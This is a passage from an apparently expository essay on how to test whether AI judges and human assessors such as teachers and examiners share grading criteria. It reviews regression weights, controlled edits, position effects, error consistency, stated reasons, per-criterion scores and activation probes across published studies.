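Each $d$ records which answer had more of an attribute, and each $w$ is the weight of that attribute. When Cao and colleagues fitted the weights on separate halves of the data, each judge's weights were almost identical across the halves, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99. Between different judges, the weights had an average correlation of only 0.61. The correlation was 0.58 when they used the same attribute verdicts for all the judges, so differences in how judges perceived the attributes can't explain why their weights differed. For example, Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

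This shows that AI judges differ from each other, but it doesn't show that they differ from people. Cao and colleagues included a small human study, in which seven people agreed on 93% of attribute comparisons but only 58% of overall choices. However, the study used only 21 disputed cases, chosen partly because the differences between the answers were easy to inspect, and it did not estimate weights for the human raters.

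Cao and colleagues also compared the judges with reference labels, which came from human preferences, AI preferences or benchmarks. They kept each judge's attribute verdicts but chose new weights to match the labels. On pairs not used for choosing the weights, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Some of the original disagreement therefore came from how the judges combined the attributes. The remaining 28% could come from misjudged attributes, qualities missing from the list of 87 or errors in the labels.

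### Limits of comparing coefficients

Leaving out a feature can hide a large difference in weights. In the earlier example, judge A gives argument a weight of 0.8 and fluency 0.2, judge B does the reverse, and the two features have a correlation of 0.7. If a researcher measures only fluency, its coefficient will be 0.76 for A and 0.94 for B, because it also includes part of the effect of argument. B gives fluency four times as much weight as A does, but B's coefficient is only about a quarter larger. This is a serious problem for studies of essays, since spelling and length are much easier to measure than the quality of an argument.

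Measuring more features helps, but overlapping features make the estimates less certain. When Sun and colleagues examined each feature of the data reports separately, all nine seemed to raise the odds that users would choose a report. A one-standard-deviation advantage in word count, for instance, multiplied the odds by 1.28. With all nine features in the same regression, that figure fell to 0.81 (95% interval 0.52 to 1.26), so it is no longer clear whether users like or dislike extra words. Only running time, figures, tables and the number of files still had a clear positive association. Sun and colleagues fitted this regression only to the users' votes and compared users with the AI judges one feature at a time, so an apparent preference for tool use might be a preference for something that accompanies it.

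Researchers can use an AI model to rate qualities that are hard to count, as Maia Polo and colleagues did for creativity. But if that model shares a bias with the AI judge, such as treating ornate language as creative, the judge will seem to value creativity when it is really rewarding ornate language.

Even a precise coefficient may not show that a judge uses a feature. The raters of the American school essays might have rewarded length itself, perhaps because a full page looks like more effort. Or they might have ignored length and rewarded evidence and explanation, which take up space. Either preference would produce a strong correlation between length and score, but only raters who rewarded length itself would give a higher score to an essay padded with empty sentences.

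## What happens when one feature is changed and the rest is held fixed?

In a controlled edit, a researcher makes two versions of a piece that differ in one feature, gives both to human assessors and an AI judge, and compares how much the humans' verdicts change with how much the AI's do. For example, a researcher can pad an essay with empty sentences to test whether a judge rewards length itself.

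A controlled edit avoids the main weakness of comparing regression coefficients. In the earlier example, judges A and B weighted fluency at 0.2 and 0.8, but a regression that left out argument estimated those weights as 0.76 and 0.94. If an editor makes every essay one standard deviation more fluent and leaves the argument unchanged, A's scores rise by 0.2 and B's by 0.8, which are their true weights. Nobody has to measure the argument, because it is the same in both versions.

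### Comparing the effects on people and AI

Let $H_0$ and $H_1$ be the average human scores for the original and edited versions, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ the AI judge's. The difference in effect is

$$D = (A_1 - A_0) - (H_1 - H_0)$$

Suppose an editor corrects the spelling in 40 essays. The teachers' average mark rises from 60 to 63 and the AI's from 52 to 59. Then $D$ is 7 − 3 = 4, so the AI gives an average of four more marks than the teachers for the same correction. The AI's average for the original essays was eight marks lower than the teachers', but this doesn't affect $D$.

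$D$ depends on how widely each judge spreads its marks. A second edit that ought to matter, such as removing the evidence for an essay's main claim, helps to correct for this. If removing the evidence lowers the teachers' scores by nine marks and the AI's by seven, then correct spelling counts a third as much as evidence for the teachers and just as much as evidence for the AI. Stretching or compressing a judge's scale would not change these ratios.

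In comparative judgement, showing judges the two versions side by side reveals which one they prefer, but not how much weight they give to fluency. Judges A and B would both choose the more fluent version every time, however small the weight, since the versions don't differ in anything else. To measure the weight, researchers can have judges compare each version with other essays. If argument and fluency have a correlation of 0.7, making an average essay one standard deviation more fluent raises its chance of beating a random essay from 50% to 58% with judge A, and from 50% to 80% with judge B.

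### Examiners and features they should ignore

Chambers and Cunningham (2022), in *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement*, used this design with human examiners. They took 40 scripts from a GCSE physical education exam, marked out of 60, and changed each of four features in ten scripts. Under the mark scheme, none of the changes should have affected a script's mark more than trivially.

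Volunteers copied the scripts by hand. For three of the features, the same volunteer wrote out both versions, so the handwriting did not vary. To test handwriting, volunteers copied hard-to-read scripts more legibly. To test missing answers, they left blanks in place of wrong answers that had earned no marks.

Ten experienced examiners each ranked 20 packs of four scripts, which mixed these scripts with unedited ones from the previous year. No examiner saw both versions of a script or knew about the edits. Chambers and Cunningham turned the rankings into a scale and converted the differences to marks. The intervals below are a rough calculation from their standard errors.

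| Change to the script | Average effect in marks | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neater appearance, such as no crossings-out | +1.0 | −6 to +8 |
| More legible handwriting | +4.7 | 0 to +9 |
| Corrected spelling, punctuation and grammar | +1.3 | −2 to +5 |
| Blanks instead of wrong answers | −5.2 | −10 to −1 |

The blanks clearly affected the examiners' judgments, while the handwriting result was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.054). Five marks out of 60 is a large effect for something that should not count, although the scripts were extreme cases, with 6 to 14 unanswered questions each. In a similar 2009 experiment with chemistry scripts, Bramley also found that blanks lowered a script's rank, by about two marks, but that result could have been due to chance.

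Chambers and Cunningham conclude that appearance and spelling did not seem to affect the examiners, but ten scripts per feature are too few to rule out a moderate effect. For appearance, the interval includes an effect as large as the one for handwriting. The conclusion is better supported for spelling, because earlier studies also found that it had little influence.

A large $D$ doesn't necessarily mean the AI judge is at fault, because human assessors respond to features they should ignore. An AI judge that works from an accurate typed transcription cannot respond to handwriting, so its $D$ for legibility on these scripts would be about −5 marks, and the error would mostly be the examiners'. Some of the human effect may be legitimate, because an examiner can't give credit for an answer that nobody can read.

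### Changing only the order

Swapping the order of two scripts isolates the effect of position because no words change. In its early test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, No More Marking asked the model for 398 judgements on 48 stories by ten-year-olds, all of which teachers had already compared. The model changed 23% of its decisions when the stories swapped places, and it tended to prefer the second one. The company contrasted this with its teachers, who had chosen the script on the left in 51% of more than 37 million decisions. In the same test, inserted endorsements could also sway the model.

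The 23% is how often the model changed its decision when the stories swapped places, while the 51% is how often the teachers chose the left script. A teacher who tossed a coin would choose the left script half the time, but would change half of those decisions on a second viewing. If all of the model's changed decisions favoured the second story, it would choose that story about 62% of the time, which is comparable with the teachers' 51%. The model was probably more biased towards one position than the teachers. But the company's figures don't show how often a teacher would change a decision if the scripts swapped places.

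### The same edits for people and AI

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, gave people and AI judges the same edited chatbot answers. They used an AI model to make answers longer, vaguer, more list-like, more jargon-heavy or more flattering to the user, with 100 pairs for each feature. Three people compared the two versions in each pair, and the majority decided the human verdict. The AI judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and four reward models, which score answers so that developers can use the scores to train chatbots.

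For each feature, skew is how often a judge chose the edited version, and miscalibration is how often an AI judge's choice differed from the human majority's. The three general-purpose models chose the more flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50%. These models also chose the vaguer answer more often than people did, and their choices differed most from the human majority's on length and vagueness.

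Part of the gap on flattery may come from ties. People could declare a tie, but the formula counts a pair in favour of the edited version only if most people chose it. If a fifth of the flattery pairs had ended without a majority for either version, people would have preferred flattery in 50 of the 80 pairs they decided, or 63%, which would still be below the AI figures.

The reward models and people preferred lists about equally, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. But two judges who each chose the list 90% of the time, independently of each other, would disagree on just 18%. So the low disagreement shows a shared preference for lists, but little agreement about when a list is a bad idea.

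For flattery, the reward models' skew was slightly below that of people, so $D$ was close to zero. But the models disagreed with people on 41% of the pairs, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. An edit can have the same average effect on two judges even if they respond to it in different pieces of text, so researchers should report both $D$ and the disagreement rate.

The study also shows how observational data can mislead. In a sample of the reward models' training data, people chose the answer with jargon 54% of the time when only one of the two answers contained it. The correlation between jargon and human preference was lower in the edited pairs, where the answers differed in fewer other ways. Perhaps the answers with jargon in the training data also tended to be better informed.

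Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature was always labeled as worse. Average disagreement with people fell from 39% to 33%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose for lists and flattery, which the reward models had not been overvaluing. A developer would need the human judgments from the experiment to tell which preferences to correct.

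### What current models do

Most experiments on newer models have no human comparison, so they show whether a feature affects the AI but not whether it affects people equally. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, changed only the name in job applications, credit files and emergency medical cases. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

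None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. Job applications with names that signalled a Black applicant scored 0.047 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those with names that signalled a White applicant. When the models ranked four candidates, being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 positions. This was more than the largest effect of a name, though the difference could be due to chance.

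The author's name displayed beside a text has a clear effect on AI judges' scores. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) changed this name. In an analysis that excluded the two judges that distinguished least between texts, the displayed name had an estimated effect of 0.47 on the average score. The actual author had an effect of 0.08, which was not statistically significant once the texts were matched for quality.

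Such labels can sway people too. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which signs of authority influenced both human and AI judges, but the two differed in how they dealt with misinformation. No published experiment seems to have given the same edited pieces of school writing to teachers and a current AI judge. No More Marking could run one cheaply because it already has the typed text, the AI judges and thousands of teachers.

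### Edits that change too much

Changing exactly one feature of a text is hard. One example from Bharadwaj and colleagues pairs a short sentence on the benefits of exercise with a longer version that also recommends at least 30 minutes a day, mentions cortisol and replaces plain claims with "may". A judge might prefer the longer version for its length, extra information, technical vocabulary or caution.

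AI rewriting also tends to make other changes, such as smoothing the grammar. *RATE* (2024), the method that Bharadwaj and colleagues used, addresses this by rewriting twice. The AI first rewrites an answer to add the feature, then rewrites the result to remove it, and the judge compares the two rewrites. Suppose the polish from rewriting raises a score by 0.5 and extra length lowers it by 0.2. Comparing the original with one rewrite would give +0.3, so length would seem to help. Comparing the two rewrites would give −0.2, because both are equally polished. *RATE* found that single and double rewrites gave significantly different estimates for length, complexity and other features.

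Double rewriting can't remove a side effect that occurs only when the AI adds the feature, such as the new facts in the longer answer about exercise, so someone still has to read the pairs. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), a limit on output length cut one model's deliberately false answers to a few words, which produced a large and statistically robust artefact in the data.

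Even careful researchers can accidentally compare different texts. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, racial bias seemed to shift by 0.32 points. They then noticed that the Black and White names in that test were on different applications. The shift was 0.01 points when both groups had the same applications.

Judges can also recognise a test when the edit is obvious. When the models Vohra and Ravikiran tested ranked four applications that differed only in the name, they called it a tie every time, and in 89% of cases they described the task as a test of fairness or bias. They gave the same ties when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties are not evidence that the models hid a preference. But we can't learn from such a test how much weight the models give each feature. Mixing the edited versions with other work, as Chambers and Cunningham did, largely avoids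 this problem.

### Random changes in the verdict

Some verdicts would change even without an edit. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of fairness tests for medical AI, recommends running the unchanged input repeatedly and comparing the results with those for the edited version. Suppose an AI judge gives an essay a pass with probability 0.6, and an edit raises this to 0.7. If the judge assesses each version once, the verdicts will differ 46% of the time. Two runs on the same version would differ 45% of the time on average, so the 46% mostly reflects variation between runs rather than a response to the edit.

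If changing a feature raises the probability of a pass from 60% to 70%, the share of verdicts that change is only one percentage point higher than random variation alone would produce, because the excess equals the square of the change in probability (0.1² = 0.01). The share of verdicts that change is therefore a poor measure of a modest effect. The change in the pass rate is much easier to detect and also shows the direction of the effect.

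Even with the model's random sampling turned off, an edit that hardly affects the judge can change its verdict. If the edit lowers the probability of a pass from 0.51 to 0.49, a judge that always gives its more probable verdict will change from pass to fail.

Comparing a text with an edited version of itself also makes order effects worse. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, had nine small AI models compare human and AI summaries of about 100 words. The more phrases the two summaries shared, the more often the verdict depended on which summary came first. Two versions of the same essay share nearly all their phrases, so a head-to-head test needs to present them in both orders.

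### Scales that run out of room

A rating scale with a fixed top and bottom can make judges with the same criteria appear to differ. Suppose correcting an essay's spelling raises every judge's opinion of it by one point on a scale from 1 to 5 that allows fractions. A teacher who would have given it 3 now gives it 4. A more generous AI judge that would have given it 4.8 can only raise its rating to 5. The measured effects are 1.0 and 0.2, so $D$ is −0.8 even though the judges value spelling equally.

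A judge that rarely gives the lowest score can make the effect of a change look smaller. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of whether chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment, measures each effect as the score in a test condition minus the score in a control condition. One of its two AI judges gave the control conversations an average of 0.29. The other rarely gave a zero and averaged 1.21, which left less room for the test condition to score higher. Of 24 tests in one group, 22 were significant with the first judge and 12 with the second. With the second judge, the effects for two Claude models became negative. The two judges still ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, so close agreement on a ranking doesn't guarantee agreement on how much a feature matters.

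If many scores lie at the ends of the scale, a Tobit model can help, because it treats a top score as "at least this high" and estimates the change in the underlying opinion. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of people's attitudes to policy, used both this model and ordinary regression. The estimates were nearly the same (0.13 and 0.12) when fewer than 1% of people had chosen the top answer. In a second study, where the treatment had raised the share of top answers by 7–11 percentage points, the Tobit estimates were larger.

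The form of the scale can also affect ratings. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) varied the number of points and whether the scale was centred on zero, and toxicity ratings were the most sensitive to these choices. It would be sensible to repeat an editing experiment on two scales before attributing $D$ to a difference in criteria.

An AI judge can have a preference that its whole-number scores don't show. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of AI judges for speech, adding silence to a recording left 84–86% of one judge's scores unchanged. When the judge had to compare the two versions, it chose the padded one only 7% of the time. The unchanged scores suggest that this preference against silence may be too weak to matter much in ordinary scoring.

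### Choosing pairs in which features conflict

Researchers can avoid rewriting by pairing real pieces that each do better on a different feature, such as a short essay with strong ideas and a long one with weak ideas. Such pairs are rare in a random sample, but they reveal a difference in weights much more clearly than random pairs do, as the example of judges A and B showed.

The essays may still differ in other ways, such as handwriting or topic, so this test is less controlled than an edit. It also needs one group of teachers to select the pairs and a different group to judge them. If a teacher overrates the ideas in a short essay and it gets into the sample as a result, other teachers will tend to like it less, and length will seem to matter more to them than it does. The human baseline must come from the same pairs, because people also agree less on difficult choices.

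Researchers in computer vision have created conflicts between features. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used images that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The object that a person or program names then indicates whether they rely on shape or texture. An equivalent for essays would combine the argument of one with the prose style of another, though that would bring back the problems of rewriting.

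### Whether people and AI make the same mistakes

Geirhos and colleagues also proposed a test called error consistency, which asks whether two judges get the same items wrong more often than their accuracies predict. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share of items equal to

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

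Error consistency is Cohen's kappa computed on whether each answer is right or wrong, with the agreement expected by chance based on each judge's accuracy. Two judges who are each right 80% of the time should both be right or both be wrong on 68% of items by chance. Their error consistency is 0.5 if the actual figure is 84%, but only 0.06 if it is 70%, in which case they probably make mistakes for different reasons.

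Geirhos and colleagues compared the errors of people and 16 image-recognition programs. People's errors were fairly consistent with each other, and the programs' errors were even more so. But there was almost no consistency between people's errors and the programs' errors on line drawings or on images with conflicting shape and texture. These are old vision programs, so the result is not evidence about current AI judges of writing. Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors "a necessary, but not a sufficient condition for similar strategies".

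Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that if two judges are equally accurate, $\kappa$ is the share of verdicts that one would have to copy from the other, with the rest independent, to produce the observed overlap. They also show that estimates of $\kappa$ are very uncertain, with a 95% interval about 0.2 wide even with 400 items. When they reanalysed earlier vision research, the gap between humans and machines remained, but many reported differences between models could have been due to chance.

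A difference in accuracy caps $\kappa$. Suppose people are right on 70% of items and an AI judge is right on 95%. Even if people miss every item that the AI misses, $\kappa$ cannot exceed 0.22. A more accurate AI judge can therefore seem unlike people just because it makes fewer mistakes. Klein and colleagues recommend using items that people get right about half the time, which removes this distortion.

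Essays have no right answers, but a researcher could create one by weakening the argument in one of two otherwise identical essays, then check whether teachers and the AI judge miss the same changes. They may do so simply because some changes are subtle. If half the changes are obvious (99% accuracy for both judges) and half are subtle (60%), $\kappa$ for their errors will be 0.23 even if those errors are independent within each half. It would be better to compare changes of similar difficulty and to calculate $\kappa$ between two teachers on the same essays as a baseline.

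## Do stated reasons and separate criterion scores show shared criteria?

Asking judges for their reasons is much easier than making controlled edits. Teachers can note why they preferred an essay, AI judges can easily explain every verdict, and both can score ideas, structure and spelling separately. If the explanations or the separate scores match, that seems more direct evidence of shared criteria than matching verdicts.

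### What examiners say they look for

In a trial of comparative judgement, 23 geography teachers and examiners compared 564 essays on river flooding without a mark scheme. After each choice they could type a short note about what was most on their minds, and they left usable notes on 92% of their 3,519 decisions. In *Testing the validity of judgements about geography essays*, Whitehouse (2013) counted 2,946 mentions of geographical knowledge and 2,011 of skills such as making an argument. Only 36 notes dealt with length and 16 with handwriting.

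In their notes, the judges described the better essays in much the same terms as the exam's mark scheme, for example by praising a range of detailed case studies. Whitehouse concludes that they shared criteria, which they had learned through teaching and examining. The notes are good evidence that the judges shared a vocabulary, but not that they gave each criterion the same weight, because a judge who mentions case studies might base most of the judgement on them or only a little.

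Judges rarely mentioned length or handwriting, and Whitehouse also infers from this that they had little influence. That inference is doubtful, because judges who know that length should not count have a reason to leave it out of their stated reasons, and they may not notice its effect. For one strong essay, a judge wrote only "length", while another credited its greater detail. Both may have been responding to the same extra paragraphs. Whitehouse acknowledges that similar words may refer to different features, and that judges may have felt a need to justify their choices.

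Watching examiners work can reveal more than reading their notes. In *How do judges in Comparative Judgement exercises make their judgements?*, Leech and Chambers (2022) observed ten examiners thinking aloud during the physical education experiment on handwriting, spelling and blank answers. The examiners had instructions to rank scripts by overall performance and not to re-mark them, but three added up marks, one judged purely holistically, and the other six mixed the two methods. Leech and Chambers report that these differences did not seem to cause major problems for the results.

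The experiment also lets us check the examiners' stated reasons. When surveyed afterwards about how they had decided, half of them first mentioned the number of correct answers, or something equivalent. Yet replacing wrong answers with blanks lowered a script's mark by about five out of 60, although the number of correct answers stayed the same. If the blanks influenced only the other half of the examiners, they must have lowered those examiners' marks by about ten on average. Some examiners also named spelling, which had no clear effect in the experiment.

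### Why reasons can mislead

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a classic review in psychology, argues that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. They may not notice something that influenced them, or may notice it without realising that it changed their response. When asked for an explanation, they rely on a theory of what would plausibly have caused the response. A teacher who believes that evidence makes an essay good will then give the evidence as the reason for a judgement, even if a neat layout decided it.

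The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports as useful data, particularly when people think aloud during a task. But even if people can often report their thoughts accurately, two judges with the same theory of good writing can give the same explanation for verdicts they reached in different ways.

This problem is at least as serious for AI judges. Language models learn from human writing that includes feedback on essays, so they can produce reasons that teachers find plausible regardless of what determined the score. If a model gives its score first, the explanation that follows cannot have influenced it. Asking for the explanation first makes influence possible but doesn't guarantee it.

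Users may also see only part of the model's reasoning. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, GPT-5.4 generated an average of about 1,700 to 3,550 tokens (words or parts of words) of internal reasoning per case, depending on its instructions. OpenAI returned at most a short summary, and often nothing. The model's written legal analysis was also a poor guide to whether it had predicted the court's decision correctly. Human annotators rated the analysis almost equally comprehensive when the prediction was correct (4.27 out of 5) and when it was not (4.20).

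### Do human and AI markers give similar explanations?

Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, compared the reasons that language models and a human rater gave for their scores on 30 emails by American college students learning Mandarin. Two certified raters and seven models scored the emails from 0 to 6, but written explanations were available from only one of the raters. Hua and colleagues converted each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how similar each model's explanation was to the rater's. The similarity is 1 for identical texts and about 0 for unrelated ones.

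| Model | QWK with the rater's scores | Similarity of explanations, same score | Similarity of explanations, scores one point apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.58 (one email) |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

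For six of the seven models in Hua and colleagues' study, the model's and the rater's explanations were on average more similar when their scores differed by a point than when they matched, although Hua and colleagues conclude the opposite. The models that agreed best on scores also did not give the most similar explanations. GPT-4o's scores agreed with the rater's about as well as the second rater's did (0.87). The scores from o1 agreed much less, but its explanations were closer to the rater's than GPT-4o's were. Most of these averages come from 10 to 19 emails, so the differences could be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that matching scores come with matching reasons.

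The similarity measure is also crude. Two explanations that both discuss vocabulary and organisation can score as similar even if one praises what the other criticises. Before comparing the texts, Hua and colleagues removed common words using a standard list that includes "no" and "not", which would turn "not coherent" into "coherent". Without the second rater's explanations, we can't tell whether a similarity of 0.45 or 0.60 is high, because two people who fully agree about an email might still word their reasons differently.

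### Reviews of research papers

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) is a larger and more recent comparison that covers both ratings and reasons. It uses 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The conference had rejected 100 of them, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 100 for oral presentation, which few papers receive. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed every paper once, listing its weaknesses and rating it from 0 to 10 in steps of two.

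| Median rating | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (average for each paper) | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but unlike the human ratings, theirs did not clearly separate oral papers from posters. The published test statistics seem to come from only half of the papers, 100 accepted and 50 rejected. If so, GPT-5.4 would rate a random accepted paper above a random rejected one about 79% of the time, Claude 75% and Gemini 69%, with ties counted as half. The average human rating would do so 92% of the time.

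This comparison favours the humans, because the conference used their ratings to make its decisions. Their ratings are also averages over several reviewers, which allows finer distinctions than a single rating in steps of two. The models' failure to separate oral papers from posters is therefore weak evidence that they value different features from the humans.

The same is true of GPT-5.4 and Claude rating the oral papers lower than the human reviewers did. The conference chose these papers partly because their ratings were high, and some of those ratings were high by luck, so a new human reviewer would probably rate the papers lower too.

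Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez sorted the weaknesses that people and models had listed into 14 themes. The two groups agreed in their broad verdicts and often raised several of the same themes, but models more often cited missing comparisons with existing methods, and people more often cited computing costs.

A reviewer can mention a weakness often without giving it much weight. If an AI reviewer asks for more comparisons in every review, that complaint can't explain why it prefers one paper to another. A better test would check whether a reviewer gives lower ratings to the papers that it criticizes for a particular weakness. It would also need to measure how often human reviewers give the same reasons as each other, because two people reviewing the same paper often disagree about whether to accept it and may well list different weaknesses.

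### Separate scores for separate criteria

Scores for each criterion are easier to compare than free text. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described two properties that such scores should have. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same quality agree. Discriminant validity means that measures of different qualities do not agree too closely. An AI judge's score for ideas should therefore correlate more strongly with a teacher's score for ideas than with the teacher's score for spelling. The correlations in this example are invented:

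| | First AI judge: ideas | First AI judge: spelling | Second AI judge: ideas | Second AI judge: spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher: ideas | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Teacher: spelling | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Both AI judges have reasonable convergent validity, since their scores for each criterion correlate with the teacher's. But the second judge's spelling score predicts the teacher's ideas score almost as well as its own ideas score does, so its two scores probably reflect one overall impression.

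An ordinary test of agreement could favour an AI judge that barely distinguishes between criteria. Suppose the correlation between ideas scores and spelling scores is 0.4 for the teacher, 0.4 for the first AI judge and 0.97 for the second. If everyone adds their two scores together, the second judge's totals have a correlation of 0.77 with the teacher's, while the first judge's have a correlation of only 0.71.

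### Do overall verdicts follow from criterion scores?

An AI judge may also give separate scores and then ignore them in its overall verdict. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) looked for this in Arena-Hard Auto, which uses AI judges to compare chatbots' answers to 500 difficult questions with a reference model's. They asked each judge to compare the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, consider how much each criterion should count, and then give an overall verdict. They predicted each judge's overall verdicts from its own criterion scores using two regressions, one with the scores alone and one that added their squares and products. The table shows how much variation in the verdicts the better-fitting regression left unexplained.

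| AI judge | Variation in overall verdicts left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning | 87–91% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't apply the criteria as instructed. However, a judge can follow its criteria perfectly and still have a high share of unexplained variation in its verdicts, because it was told to choose weights to suit each question. Suppose a judge considers only correctness on half of the questions and only style on the other half, and the scores for the two are unrelated. Each verdict follows exactly from one criterion score, but a regression with fixed weights would leave 50% of the variation unexplained.

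Technical failures may also contribute, because the researchers' software recorded "no preference" when it could not find a score in a judge's reply. This happened for fewer than 0.1% of GPT-4o-mini's scores but for 8–40% of DeepSeek's, depending on the setup. These problems make the figure of about 90% hard to interpret, though GPT-4o-mini's 26% shows that verdicts can follow the criteria fairly closely when a judge fills in the form properly.

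Feuer and colleagues also found correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria, and concluded that the judges could not tell them apart. This seems to conflict with the first result. If a judge's five scores for each answer were nearly identical, almost any weights would produce the same overall verdict, and the regression should explain that verdict well unless the judge relied on something else entirely.

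One possible explanation is that the correlations describe the average scores of whole chatbots, not the scores of individual answers. The chatbots in this part of the test ranged from a tiny 2022 model to GPT-4. Even a judge that distinguished the criteria well would score GPT-4 higher on nearly all of them. Comparing chatbots of similar ability and having people score the same answers would be more informative. Feuer and colleagues used no human scores, so their results don't show whether people's overall verdicts follow their criterion scores any more closely.

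### The halo effect

People also blur criteria through what psychologists call the halo effect, in which a good or bad overall impression spreads to the ratings of separate qualities. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, measured how far different judges separated coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance when scoring the 1,600 machine-written news summaries in SummEval. The researchers calculated Krippendorff's alpha between each pair of criteria, as if the two sets of scores came from two raters.

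The average alpha between criteria was 0.45 for crowd workers, who seem to have given much the same rating on all four. It was 0.05 for experts, 0.10 for the AI model Gemma 3 and 0.06 for Qwen 3.5. The AI judges therefore separated the criteria about as much as the experts did, but not in the same way. For example, the alpha between consistency and fluency was 0.43 for the experts and −0.42 for Gemma.

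That contrast may be weak evidence of how Gemma understands the two criteria, because Gemma scored consistency high and fluency much lower, and that difference alone would reduce alpha.

A high correlation between criteria also doesn't prove a halo effect, since good writers often do several things well. A researcher could separate the two explanations by adding spelling mistakes to an essay. If a judge's score for the essay's ideas then falls, the judge is probably letting spelling affect that score. Comparing the size of the fall for teachers and an AI judge would show whether they share this tendency.

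### What the score leaves out

Haldar and colleagues also recorded the two models' activations, the numbers that carry information through each network, just before each model scored a summary. They used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break these activations down into simpler patterns. For each criterion, they kept a few dozen patterns that appeared disproportionately often with summaries that experts had rated highly or poorly.

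They then trained a probe, a simple statistical model, on 1,280 summaries to predict the experts' ratings from these patterns. The table compares, by Krippendorff's alpha, the probe's predictions and the models' own scores with the experts' median ratings of the other 320 summaries.

| Criterion | Gemma 3: score | Gemma 3: probe | Qwen 3.5: score | Qwen 3.5: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
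| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probe agreed with the experts more than the model's own score did in seven of the eight cases, although the gains for relevance could be due to chance. The largest gains were for fluency, where both models' scores agreed with the experts less than expected by chance.

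Most of the gap on fluency comes from how the models used the scale. The experts' median rating was 5 out of 5 for 86% of the summaries, while Gemma matched the experts' rating only 13% of the time and usually gave a lower one. Its fluency scores still had a weak positive rank correlation with the experts' (0.25).

To check this, Haldar and colleagues trained another statistical model on the probabilities each AI judge assigned to the five possible scores. This alone raised alpha to 0.38 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen. The probes' remaining advantage of about 0.2 is better evidence that the activations contain information missing from the judges' output.

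The AI judges may have given low fluency scores because they followed the instructions too literally. The criterion included checking for capitalisation errors, and all the summaries were in lower case. If so, the AI judges and the experts gave capital letters very different weight despite having the same written criterion.

The probes don't show that the models privately share the experts' values. The probe learned its weights from the experts' ratings, so the model may not use the same weights. A teacher might know an essay's word count and ignore it when marking, but a researcher could still use the count to predict other teachers' marks. Haldar and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. To show that a model relies on a pattern, researchers would have to change the pattern and see whether the score changes.

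A claim about what an AI judge values could therefore refer to the reasons it gives, the information it holds internally or the features that change its verdicts. The features that change verdicts matter most to a pupil, who receives the judge's mark rather than one a probe could extract from the model's internal patterns. Explanations and internal patterns still help researchers decide what to test. If an AI judge gives an essay's case studies as a reason for its verdict, a researcher can remove them and see whether the verdict changes.

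## Does agreement last when people write for the AI judge?

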